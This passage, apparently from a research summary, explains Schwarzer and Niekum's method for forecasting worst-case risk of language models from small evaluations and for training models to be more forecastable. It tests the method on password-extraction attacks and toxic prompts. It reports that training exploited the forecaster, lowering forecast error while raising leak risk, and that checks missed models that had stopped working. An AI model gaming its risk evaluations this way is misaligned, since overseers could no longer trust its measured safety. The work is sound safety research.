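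A further term appears if the evaluation and deployment inputs come from different distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that this term has no upper limit, however small the Kullback–Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is. The worst scores can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

They also tested the forecasts on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The risk score came from the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For each of the 11 models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the median forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst deployment size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

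Those factors are the worst results for each model, and 44 prompts is a small evaluation. The error can also change direction. In a separate analysis of a similar score for the model Qwen3-0.6B, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000.

### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum try to reduce forecast errors by changing the model rather than the forecaster. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a larger simulated deployment. They use the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error. The *improving-only mask* discards the part of the training signal that would raise the risk of any input, and a separate term discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

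They tried this in two settings where the evaluation usually misses a rare kind of input. In a password game, a language model is told never to reveal a secret word, and about 0.3 per cent of prompts are attacks optimised by a search algorithm. A forecast from 44 prompts has to cover another 891. In a simulated grid world, an agent must reach a goal, and about 0.15 per cent of layouts are full of traps. A forecast from 96 layouts has to cover 1,920. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on passwords and layouts not used in training.

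| Method | Password game | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, same model | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training directly for lower risk or higher reward | Below 6 | 15 |
| The same, with a corrected forecast | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training for forecastability | About 60 | 14 |
| The same, with a corrected forecast | About 75 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. The highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, as it did under direct training. In the grid world, training for forecastability was no better than ordinary reward training until Schwarzer and Niekum corrected both forecasts.

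### Does this bring the original problem back?

The optimiser now works against a chosen forecaster, as it earlier worked against a chosen adversary, and it can also exploit that forecaster. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the mask and kept the same split throughout training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, partly because the model had become more dangerous. Its highest probability of a leak on new passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

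Because the split was fixed, the model also learned to fit its scores to that particular split, and the improvement did not carry over to new inputs. With the mask on and the split fixed, the error on new passwords rose to 6.36. The final method, which draws a new split at every step, reduced the error to 0.07, although it also trained for longer and differed in another detail.

Part of the gain can come from narrowing the spread of scores, which leaves less variation to forecast. In a harder version of the password game, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. Once adjusted to remove the effect of this narrowing, the error was about five times larger than before training. Schwarzer and Niekum stress that different adjustments would give different figures. A narrower range of risks does help someone who has to forecast them, but it doesn't mean that the tail has become straighter.

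They therefore developed a gentler version that limits both the squeezing and the overall change to each score. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game, or 3.5 after the same adjustment. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 with or without the adjustment, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. But each of the 40 sets still contained at least one prompt that became riskier, by up to a factor of ten.

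Two checks used measurements that played no part in training. In the harder password game, five other forecasting methods also became more accurate, with squared errors 153 to 632 times smaller. The risk score covered only the first token, so Schwarzer and Niekum also tested whether the model had merely learned to leak the password later in its reply. They sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first token. The trained model leaked it in none, and neither did a model trained directly for lower risk.

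An earlier experiment on the toxic prompts shows how such checks can fail. All 12 training runs improved the forecast, and the five forecasting methods not used in training also showed an improvement at every model size. But the models had stopped working. When Schwarzer and Niekum gave 16 ordinary prompts to three of them, none produced a usable reply, and most replies consisted of asterisks. The training term meant to preserve ordinary behaviour measured change at the token that opens the model's reasoning, while the risk score was based on the first token of a reply with reasoning switched off. Training could therefore ruin the replies with little penalty. The other forecasting methods couldn't detect this because they used the same risk scores. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method. In the gentler version, they measured the change at the correct token,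 and those models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

The method also cannot correct for rare inputs that never appear in training. In one test, the evaluation contained only the mildest family of password prompts and the deployment contained the others. Training still reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but the training data had the same division between mild and dangerous prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test a kind of attack that was new to the model.

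Training also needs risk scores for whole simulated deployments, the largest of which had about 2,000 inputs. To train in the same way for a deployment of ten billion prompts, a developer would first have to score ten billion prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluations, which would justify the one-time effort of building the large training sets.
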